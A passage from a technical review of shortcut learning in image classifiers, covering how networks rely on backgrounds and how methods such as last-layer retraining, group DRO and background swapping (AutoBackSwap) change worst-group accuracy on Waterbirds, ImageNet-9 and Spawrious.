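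To explain this, Xing and colleagues consider two equally large sub-collections that have no camera views and no tasks in common. They measure the link between view and task by normalised mutual information, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other:

$$\bar{I} = \frac{4}{C+4}$$

Here $C$ is the sum of the entropies, in bits, of the views and the tasks within each of the two parts. If each part has one view and one task, $C$ is 0 and $\bar{I}$ is 1. If each part has four equally common views and four equally common tasks in every combination, each of the four entropies is 2 bits, so $C$ is 8 and $\bar{I}$ falls to 1/3. The number of recordings doesn't affect either value. Even in the second case, the view still identifies which half of the collection a task comes from. That link disappears only if the two parts share views or tasks.

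A test with a real robot arm supports the claim that overlap matters. The training recordings showed two objects, each from its own camera position. When the researchers swapped the camera positions, the robot succeeded in only 20% of trials and often went for the wrong object. Adding recordings of a third object from both positions raised success to 75% and eliminated the shortcut behaviour.

The new recordings contained no minority examples in the strict sense, because neither of the original objects appeared from the other position. But they did show that the camera position doesn't determine the task. Exceptions involving one class may therefore weaken a shortcut for other classes, which would make useful exceptions much easier to collect. However, the experiment included no comparison with an equal number of extra recordings of the original two objects, so some of the improvement may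 have come from having more training data.

More varied training data can also do harm if the variation is correlated with the label. In a simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera positions from two to ten by giving each task its own position. Success fell to zero when tasks were paired with each other's camera positions. Adding X-rays from the second hospital had a similar effect because the variation they introduced was correlated with the diagnosis.

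Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, calculate how much data diversity can replace. Their model assumes linear relations and Gaussian data from several environments, such as different hospitals. Let $\gamma$ measure how much the spurious features differ between environments, $E$ the number of environments, $d$ the number of features and $k$ the number of core dimensions. If the environments differ in enough directions to expose every spurious feature, the number of examples needed from each is proportional to

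$$n^{*} \propto \frac{k(d-k)}{E\,\gamma^2}$$

Multiplying by $E$ gives the total number of examples required, which depends on $\gamma$ but not on the number of environments. Halving $\gamma$, the difference between environments, quadruples this total. If $\gamma$ is zero, even unlimited data may not be enough to identify the core features. The formula applies to methods that use environment labels, so it doesn't predict how ERM would behave.

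Some evidence suggests that varied exceptions also help with shortcuts that are absent from the training data. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested large vision-language models on pictures containing many kinds of spurious cue. It reports that fine-tuning on a diverse set of these cues improved accuracy on cues left out of the training. Increasing the share of pictures with such cues in the fine-tuning set helped further but lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures.

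### Pretraining on larger collections

Pretraining adds far more images than most people could label themselves, but early results were discouraging. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) concluded that even training on 1,000 times more data fell far short of closing the accuracy gaps between familiar and changed conditions.

Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, examined what pretraining contributes when labelled images are scarce. Their small training sets had 1, 5 or about 13 images per class from ImageNet, 1,370 to 25,931 images in all from iWildCam, and 3,000 to 30,000 from Camelyon17. They also trained on the full datasets, then fitted a curve that predicts a network's accuracy in changed conditions from its accuracy in familiar ones:

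$$\ln\frac{a_{\text{new}}}{1-a_{\text{new}}} \approx w\,\ln\frac{a_{\text{known}}}{1-a_{\text{known}}} + b$$

On iWildCam, a single curve relating accuracy at known camera sites to accuracy at new ones explained 96% of the variation among networks trained on 1% to 100% of the images. More labelled images therefore improved accuracy at new sites, but mostly by the amount expected from the improvement at known sites. This resembles the ImageNet-9 result, where accuracy rose with little change in the gap. On Camelyon17, the equivalent curve explained only 50% of the variation, so accuracy at the training hospitals predicted accuracy at a new hospital much less well.

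The next table compares pretraining methods for vision transformers of the same size. Singh and colleagues left the pretrained networks unchanged and trained only a classifier on their features. Accuracy is in per cent, averaged over the three small training sets:

| Pretraining | iWildCam, known sites | iWildCam, new sites | Camelyon17, known hospitals | Camelyon17, new hospital |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
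| CLIP, about 400 million captioned pictures | 23.8 | 19.1 | 84.9 | 77.3 |
| ImageNet-21k, with labels | 16.8 | 16.9 | 85.2 | 81.1 |
| Standard ImageNet, with labels | 22.3 | 18.6 | 83.4 | 83.2 |
| Standard ImageNet, without labels (DINO) | 27.4 | 19.8 | 86.9 | 84.3 |

DINO had the highest accuracy in every column, although CLIP was trained on roughly 300 times as many images. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of ImageNet, gave worse results in new conditions than pretraining on the standard version.

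CLIP did much better on everyday objects. Using only the class names, it averaged 57.4% on sketches, artworks and other altered versions of ImageNet, compared with 22.0% for DINO with a few labelled images per class. Large-scale pretraining seems to help most when the new task's images resemble those people post online. None of these tests isolates the background, so they can't show whether CLIP did better because it relies less on backgrounds.

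A newer comparison does vary the background. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 models pretrained on 13 million to 12.8 billion images. One of the tests, UrbanCars, uses images of city and country cars pasted onto city or country scenes, with a second object such as a traffic light or a cow. Models pretrained on more data tended to have higher worst-group accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.41 on UrbanCars and 0.57 on CelebA. On UrbanCars, model size had almost no correlation with worst-group accuracy.

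The choice of pictures also appeared to matter. Models trained on one curated collection of about 2 billion pictures averaged 78.7% on the worst group in UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on 2.5 billion pictures from a general web crawl. These averages cover different types of model, and the curated collection had also undergone a further step called dataset reinforcement, so the results don't justify attributing the whole difference to curation, as Sarridis and colleagues do. Models trained on larger and curated collections still tended to do better when the type of model, image resolution and patch size were held fixed.

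Pretraining may help by supplying counterexamples that the small labelled set lacks. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) used photographs of cats and dogs in which the animal's colour was linked to the label. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch relied on colour, while one pretrained on ImageNet relied more on the animal. The paper attributes this difference to ImageNet already containing dogs and cats.

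The same idea could explain why training on all of ImageNet narrowed the BG-gap. The full dataset has hundreds of classes outside the nine groups in ImageNet-9, such as tents and fences. From a picture of a tent in a forest, a model can learn that a forest doesn't always mean a bird, much as the model in the robot experiment could learn from the third object that the camera position doesn't determine the task. Xiao and colleagues suggested that pictures from other classes might be responsible, but they didn't test this.

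### The number and share of exceptions

As a dataset grows, the number of minority examples can rise while their share stays the same. Balanced subsampling kept the number of examples in the rarest group fixed but raised their share, and worst-group accuracy improved. This suggests that share itself has a large effect, at least for big networks that can memorise a few minority examples. For web-scale pretraining, nobody has counted how often each object appears on each background, so the correlation with dataset size could reflect more minority examples, more varied ones, or better recognition of objects.

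The explanation is also untested for the smallest datasets. Even the smallest set in the ImageNet-9 experiment had over 1,200 pictures per class, probably enough to include many exceptions. When 5% of pictures are exceptions, most sets of ten contain none, so going from ten pictures to a hundred could reduce reliance on the background much more than going from 45,000 to 180,000. An experiment that started with ten pictures and added typical pictures and exceptions separately would show how much each contributes to the benefit.

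## What happens when the link between class and background is broken

If networks rely on backgrounds because the training images link backgrounds to classes, they should rely on them less when that link is broken, even if the objects stay the same. Cropping images to the object and discarding majority images both improved results, but cropping also enlarges the object, and discarding images shrinks the training set. Interventions that change fewer things at once are better tests of why networks use the background.

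### Shuffling the backgrounds in ImageNet-9

Xiao and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on altered versions of the ImageNet-9 training set, each with about 45,000 images. They pasted the objects onto backgrounds from the same class, from random classes, or from the next class on the list, so that all pictures of one class had backgrounds from one particular other class. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

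| Backgrounds in training | Tested on unaltered images | Same-class backgrounds | Random backgrounds | Next-class backgrounds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unaltered | 86.0 | 73.8 | 53.6 | 48.8 |
| Same class | 75.0 | 74.4 | 51.4 | 45.4 |
| Random | 73.2 | 71.3 | 71.5 | 71.1 |
| Next class | 52.3 | 48.5 | 53.3 | 78.1 |

The network trained on random backgrounds scored about 71% on all three kinds of pasted image, so its BG-gap had vanished. Xiao and colleagues report that it beat a normally trained network by 17.3 points on random backgrounds (17.9 in their table) and by 22.3 points on next-class backgrounds.

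Training on next-class backgrounds also put every object against an unusual background, but it replaced the old link between class and background with a new one. That network did best when the new link held, and it classified only about half of the unaltered images correctly. Training on unusual backgrounds therefore doesn't make a network robust if the backgrounds still predict the class.

Training on objects pasted onto random backgrounds lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 12.7 points. Pasting them onto backgrounds from the same class lowered it by 10.9 points, even though this preserves the link between class and background. Most of the 12.7-point drop therefore seems to come from training on cut-and-paste images, and only about 2 points from losing the background as a cue.

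The result also shows that 45,000 images were enough to learn much more about the objects than the ordinary network used. It does not show whether the ordinary network failed to learn this information or learned it but gave it too little weight.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, separated these two possibilities. The last layer of a ResNet-50 receives 2,048 features of the picture and adds them up with adjustable weights to get a score for each class. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), changes only those weights:

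1. Train the whole network with ERM on the skewed training set.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest of the network.
3. Compute the features of a small set of images with equal numbers from every combination of class and background.
4. Train a new last layer on these features, with a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero.

For Waterbirds, the balanced set had about 500 images from the validation data. DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Average accuracy, weighted by the groups' shares of the training set, fell by about 4 points on both.

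A weighted sum can't recognise a bird unless the features already distinguish one kind of bird from another. Since DFR left the features unchanged, the original network must have computed them and weighted them badly. The toy model shows how balanced data correct the weights. With equal numbers of majority and minority images, the average loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\bigl(1+e^{-(w_o+w_b)}\bigr)+\tfrac{1}{2}\log\bigl(1+e^{-(w_o-w_b)}\bigr)$$

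Changing the sign of $w_b$ only swaps the two terms of the loss, and the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), so for any object weight it is lowest at $w_b = 0$. The toy model's sum describes these networks fairly well, because Kirichenko and colleagues found that the score for a full Waterbirds image was close to the score for the bird alone plus the score for the scene alone.

They also tested ordinary ERM networks on birds against plain grey, without any retraining. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent:

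| Training images that follow the usual pattern | Birds on land and water | Birds on grey |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |

Even the network trained without any birds on the wrong background recognised birds on a grey background almost as well as the network trained on balanced data.

But much of this ability came from pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues took a network trained only on ImageNet, fitted a last layer to the balanced Waterbirds images, and got a worst-group accuracy of 88.7%. When they trained on Waterbirds from scratch, ERM scored 6.9% and DFR 53.9%. On CelebA, which has over 30 times as many training images, DFR reached 85.0% from scratch. A few thousand images are apparently too few to learn what birds look like, so a small dataset can leave a network without the object features that DFR needs.

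The strength of the link also affects whether the network learns the object. On coloured digits, with no pretraining, DFR reached 91.6% when colour matched the class in 95% of training images and 77.3% when it always matched. A network trained without any link scored 94.5%. The result was worse for pictures that paired a digit with a car or truck. When the digit always matched the label, the network's features predicted the vehicle only slightly better than those of a network trained on digits alone, but with 1% of exceptions they predicted it almost as well as possible. Simplicity bias can therefore keep a network from learning a difficult object, but in this experiment a few exceptions prevented this.

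### Balance and held-out images

In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that retraining the last layer didn't improve worst-group accuracy over ERM when the new images had the same mix of groups as the training set, but helped greatly when the mix was more even. Some earlier studies had reported gains from retraining on skewed images, which suggested that retraining alone might help. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues attribute those gains to steps such as balancing the classes or giving more weight to misclassified images, which indirectly make the groups more equal.

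The result also depends on whether the network has already trained on the balanced images. On CelebA, Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer on balanced images from the training set and got a worst-group accuracy of 80.7%. When they left all images of blond men out of the first stage of training and used them only to retrain the last layer, accuracy rose to 89.0%. This fits the evidence that a network's features for memorised images differ from its features for new images of the same kind. A last layer retrained on memorised images therefore learns from unrepresentative examples. Someone with very few minority images may do better to save them for retraining the last layer.

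Retraining the last layer doesn't remove all of a network's reliance on the background. With an ImageNet network and random-background images from ImageNet-9, deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains only the last layer, reduced the share of objects classified as their background's class from 14.8% to 11.2%.

### Why reweighting needs minority examples

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. During training, it keeps raising the weight of whichever groups have the highest loss, so their images have more influence on the next step. Sagawa and colleagues applied group DRO to Waterbirds when they introduced the dataset.

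If $q_g$ is the current weight of group $g$ and $n_g$ its number of images, the quantity that group DRO reduces at each step is

$$\sum_{g} q_g\,\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}\ell_i$$

A group without images has no loss to measure, so the summed loss can include only the other groups. In the toy model, majority images determine only $w_o + w_b$, and reweighting those images can't determine how that total is divided between object and background. DFR has the same problem if no balanced set is available.

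### AutoBackSwap: making the missing examples

Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, create minority examples from majority ones. Their method, AutoBackSwap, has four steps:

1. Someone divides a few hundred training images into a 16 by 16 grid and marks the squares that contain the object. For Waterbirds, one person marked 287 images in just over four hours.
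2. A small network, the detector, learns from these labels and then locates the object in every training image. It uses a strict threshold when cutting out the object, to leave the scenery behind, and a looser one when clearing the background, to leave no piece of the bird there.
3. An inpainting program fills the hole in each background.
4. During training, the software rotates, resizes and shifts each object and pastes it onto a randomly chosen background.

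In the last step, the software chooses a class at random and takes the background from an image in that class. In the original images, nearly all landbirds are on land and nearly all waterbirds are on water, so each bird now appears on land about half the time. This doesn't require anyone to label the backgrounds.

Roder and Schweighofer compared AutoBackSwap with other methods on the full Waterbirds training set and on a version without the 240 minority images. AFR in the table is a variant of DFR that gives more weight to images the first network classified poorly. "Heavy augmentation" means blending pictures, swapping rectangles between them and changing their colours. A 2021 method by Chang and colleagues also replaces objects and backgrounds, but it needs an exact outline of every training object. All the trained methods fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50. All figures are percentages:

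| Method | Worst group, with minority images | Average, with minority images | Worst group, without | Average, without |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ERM | 74.9 | 93.6 | 33.4 | 68.4 |
| ERM, heavy augmentation | 74.3 | 87.4 | 15.9 | 61.5 |
| DFR | 90.7 | 94.3 | 15.1 | 60.1 |
| AFR | 78.6 | 88.5 | 22.2 | 64.2 |
| Group DRO | 82.2 | 94.8 | 27.6 | 65.3 |
| CORAL | 78.4 | 93.6 | 22.0 | 65.0 |
| Chang and colleagues | 85.7 | 95.7 | 79.1 | 91.4 |
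| AutoBackSwap | 93.0 | 95.0 | 92.2 | 95.1 |

Roder and Schweighofer also tested three large pretrained models on Waterbirds without training them on it. CLIP had a worst-group accuracy of 31.5% and an average accuracy of 60.0%. SAM 3, which outlines objects named in a prompt, had 38.0% and 64.1%, and Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about images, had 70.6% and 86.5%.

Without minority images, AutoBackSwap beat the next best method by 13.1 points. Its worst-group accuracy fell by less than a point, while DFR's fell from 90.7% to 15.1%. Kirichenko and colleagues had reached 89.9% with a network also trained without minority images, but they trained the new last layer on a balanced set that included some. The missing images therefore mattered far more for setting the last layer's weights than for learning the features.

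AutoBackSwap adds no new birds, so its success supports the view that ERM fails on this dataset because the images don't separate bird from background, rather than because they show too little of the birds. The test doesn't fully isolate this cause, since the marked squares provide extra information and resizing and rotating the birds may help by itself. Roder and Schweighofer also tuned every method with the minority images available.

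Filling the holes with the average colour of the remaining background, instead of using the inpainting program, lowered accuracy by only about 2 points. Marking too much of the image as bird also did little harm, but accuracy dropped sharply when too little was marked, perhaps because pieces of birds then stayed in the backgrounds. Choosing backgrounds at random, so that about three quarters showed land, still gave a worst-group accuracy of 91.7% without minority images. This suggests that the backgrounds don't have to be equally common as long as they are unrelated to the class.

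Heavy augmentation, by contrast, halved ERM's worst-group accuracy when minority images were missing. Roder and Schweighofer suspect that it strengthens reliance on the background. This may be because swapping rectangles between pictures also mixes their labels in proportion to area, so a patch of water without a bird still counts towards "waterbird".

### Results on images that nobody pasted together

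Waterbirds favours AutoBackSwap, because its test images are also cut-and-paste pictures. The method therefore avoids the cost that pasted training images had in ImageNet-9. Spawrious is a fairer test because an image generator drew each dog and its surroundings together. In place of hand-marked squares, Roder and Schweighofer used 400 coarse labels derived from SAM 3's outlines. The table gives the accuracy (%) on the worst combination of breed and background:

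| Method | One-to-one, easy | One-to-one, medium | One-to-one, hard | Many-to-many, easy | Many-to-many, medium | Many-to-many, hard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ERM | 89.1 | 34.5 | 71.7 | 81.1 | 50.7 | 51.3 |
| DFR | 89.6 | 45.2 | 64.5 | 75.8 | 49.8 | 39.1 |
| Group DRO | 91.9 | 54.9 | 80.1 | 77.6 | 47.3 | 47.1 |
| Chang and colleagues | 93.3 | 70.4 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 77.8 | 66.7 |
| AutoBackSwap | 88.9 | 72.5 | 81.4 | 92.6 | 78.0 | 64.3 |
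| CLIP | 79.6 | 90.3 | 79.6 | 92.4 | 87.2 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3-VL | 72.8 | 85.7 | 73.4 | 85.7 | 81.8 | 73.8 |

(The many-to-many difficulty levels follow the benchmark's software, which assigns them differently from the original paper.)

Group DRO beat ERM in all three one-to-one tasks, where every breed also appears on the beach, but did worse than ERM in all three many-to-many tasks, where no images break the link between backgrounds and pairs of breeds. This would be expected if reweighting depends on such images. AutoBackSwap beat ERM in five of the six tasks, but its lead over Chang and colleagues' method was mostly small. On the hard many-to-many task, it still misclassified about a third of the worst group's images.

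Spurious Vehicles, a new dataset by Roder and Schweighofer, comes closer to small data, with 2,048 generated images for training and validation. It shows four types of vehicle in four settings, and its training set contains no exceptions to the link between vehicle and setting. Worst-group accuracy was 9.5% with ERM, 4.8% with group DRO and 87.2% with AutoBackSwap. Replacing AutoBackSwap's rough detector with exact outlines raised its score by about 3 points, to 90.1%.

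### Why CLIP scores so low on Waterbirds

CLIP and SAM 3 scored lower on the worst group than a network trained on the skewed images, although neither had learned the link between bird and background in those images. They may rely on the background because of their pretraining, or they may not have learned which birds count as waterbirds.

There is good evidence that backgrounds affect model performance. Roder and Schweighofer report that Qwen3-VL did much worse on the same bird categories when they did not instruct it to ignore the background. In the earlier experiment, removing background components from CLIP's features also raised its worst-group accuracy considerably.

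But the low score doesn't show that CLIP generally depends on backgrounds more than an ERM network does. The same kind of CLIP model lost only 10.6 points on CounterAnimal's harder backgrounds, and it did well on Spawrious, where the class names are ordinary dog breeds. "Landbird" and "waterbird" are unusual categories whose names describe a habitat, so CLIP may match a lake to "waterbird" about as well as it matches a duck. SAM 3's score is even harder to interpret, because its answer was whichever class name produced the larger outlined area, and it isn't normally used to choose between two bird categories.

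Hill and colleagues note that some Waterbirds labels are wrong, but those errors can't explain a score of 31.5%, because trained networks exceed 90% on the same benchmark. Most likely, the vague categories "landbird" and "waterbird" make the background more influential. Asking CLIP to choose among the 200 species names, then sorting its answers into the two categories, would show how much the category names affect the score.

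### Keeping the context as a separate source

Training on swapped backgrounds teaches a network to ignore context, which is a loss when the context is informative. The method by Janouskova and colleagues, which chooses between its answers for the object and for the whole picture, keeps both sources. Its detector proposes boxes and gives each an objectness score $w_k$, which measures how clearly the box contains an object of any kind. With $p_k$ as the classifier's confidence in its answer for box $k$, the method picks the box with the highest product $w_k p_k$. It uses that box's answer if

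$$w_k\,p_k > w_1\,p_F$$

where $w_1$ is the highest objectness score in the picture and $p_F$ is the confidence for the whole picture. Otherwise it uses the answer for the whole picture.

Suppose the best box shows a cow on a beach and also has the highest objectness score, 0.6. The classifier is 80% confident in "cow" for the box and 70% confident in "seashore" for the whole picture. Multiplying both by 0.6 gives 0.48 for "cow" and 0.42 for "seashore", so the answer is "cow". If the animal is a dark blur and the confidence for the box drops to 30%, the score for "cow" falls to 0.18 and the answer is "seashore".

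The combination recovered most of what cropping had lost. With SigLIP2, it scored 0.3 points higher than using the whole picture on ordinary ImageNet images, and 1.3 points lower on classes strongly tied to their backgrounds, where cropping alone had lowered the score by 17.1 points. For fungi, a trained network scored 47.6% on whole pictures, 45.0% on crops and 48.2% with the combination. Janouskova and colleagues acknowledge that part of these gains may come just from combining two predictions.

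Training a network on crops increased the gain from 19.6 to 27.6 points on photographs chosen because classifiers fail on them, but it also increased the loss from 4.9 to 9.1 points on classes tied to their backgrounds.

The combination's weakness is that it relies on confidence to decide when to trust the background. If the classifier in the beach example were 95% confident in "seashore", the whole picture would win by 0.57 to 0.48. Networks that use shortcuts are often overconfident, so the rule is least reliable where a misleading background has the strongest effect. The damage was small on Waterbirds with corrected labels, where worst-group accuracy was 91.4% for the combination, 92.1% for the object alone and 88.5% for the whole picture. It was larger on the artificial dogs described earlier.

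### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

These experiments mostly test one known spurious feature, but real collections may contain several. In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained networks on versions of ImageNet-9 that contained backgrounds, watermarks or both as possible shortcuts. They tested the networks on images with random backgrounds, random watermarks or both. Overall, the networks trained with backgrounds alone did worst, those with watermarks alone did best, and those with both fell in between. Zhao and colleagues conclude that removing a weak shortcut such as the watermark may leave a network more dependent on a strong one such as the background.

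The toy model shows how this could happen. If a watermark $m$ also matches the label in every training image, the score becomes $w_o\,o + w_b\,b + w_m\,m$, and the smallest weights that give a margin of 1 are 1/3 each. Randomising the watermarks changes these weights to 1/2 for the object, 1/2 for the background and 0 for the watermark. Before this change, a cow on sand with the usual cow watermark scored $1/3 - 1/3 + 1/3 = 1/3$ and was classified correctly. It now scores 0, which is on the boundary between cow and camel.

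The experiment compares separate training sets, so it is only indirect evidence about removing a shortcut with a method such as DFR. Zhao and colleagues also cite earlier work on UrbanCars, which has two shortcuts, the background and a second object. That work found that reducing reliance on one shortcut increased reliance on the other.

AutoBackSwap has a similar limitation, because it leaves in place any spurious feature of the object itself, such as a colour shared by most training examples of a class. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) makes the broader objection that methods that rebalance the data often require developers to know exactly which shift to counteract, which is impractical when a dataset contains many spurious correlations.
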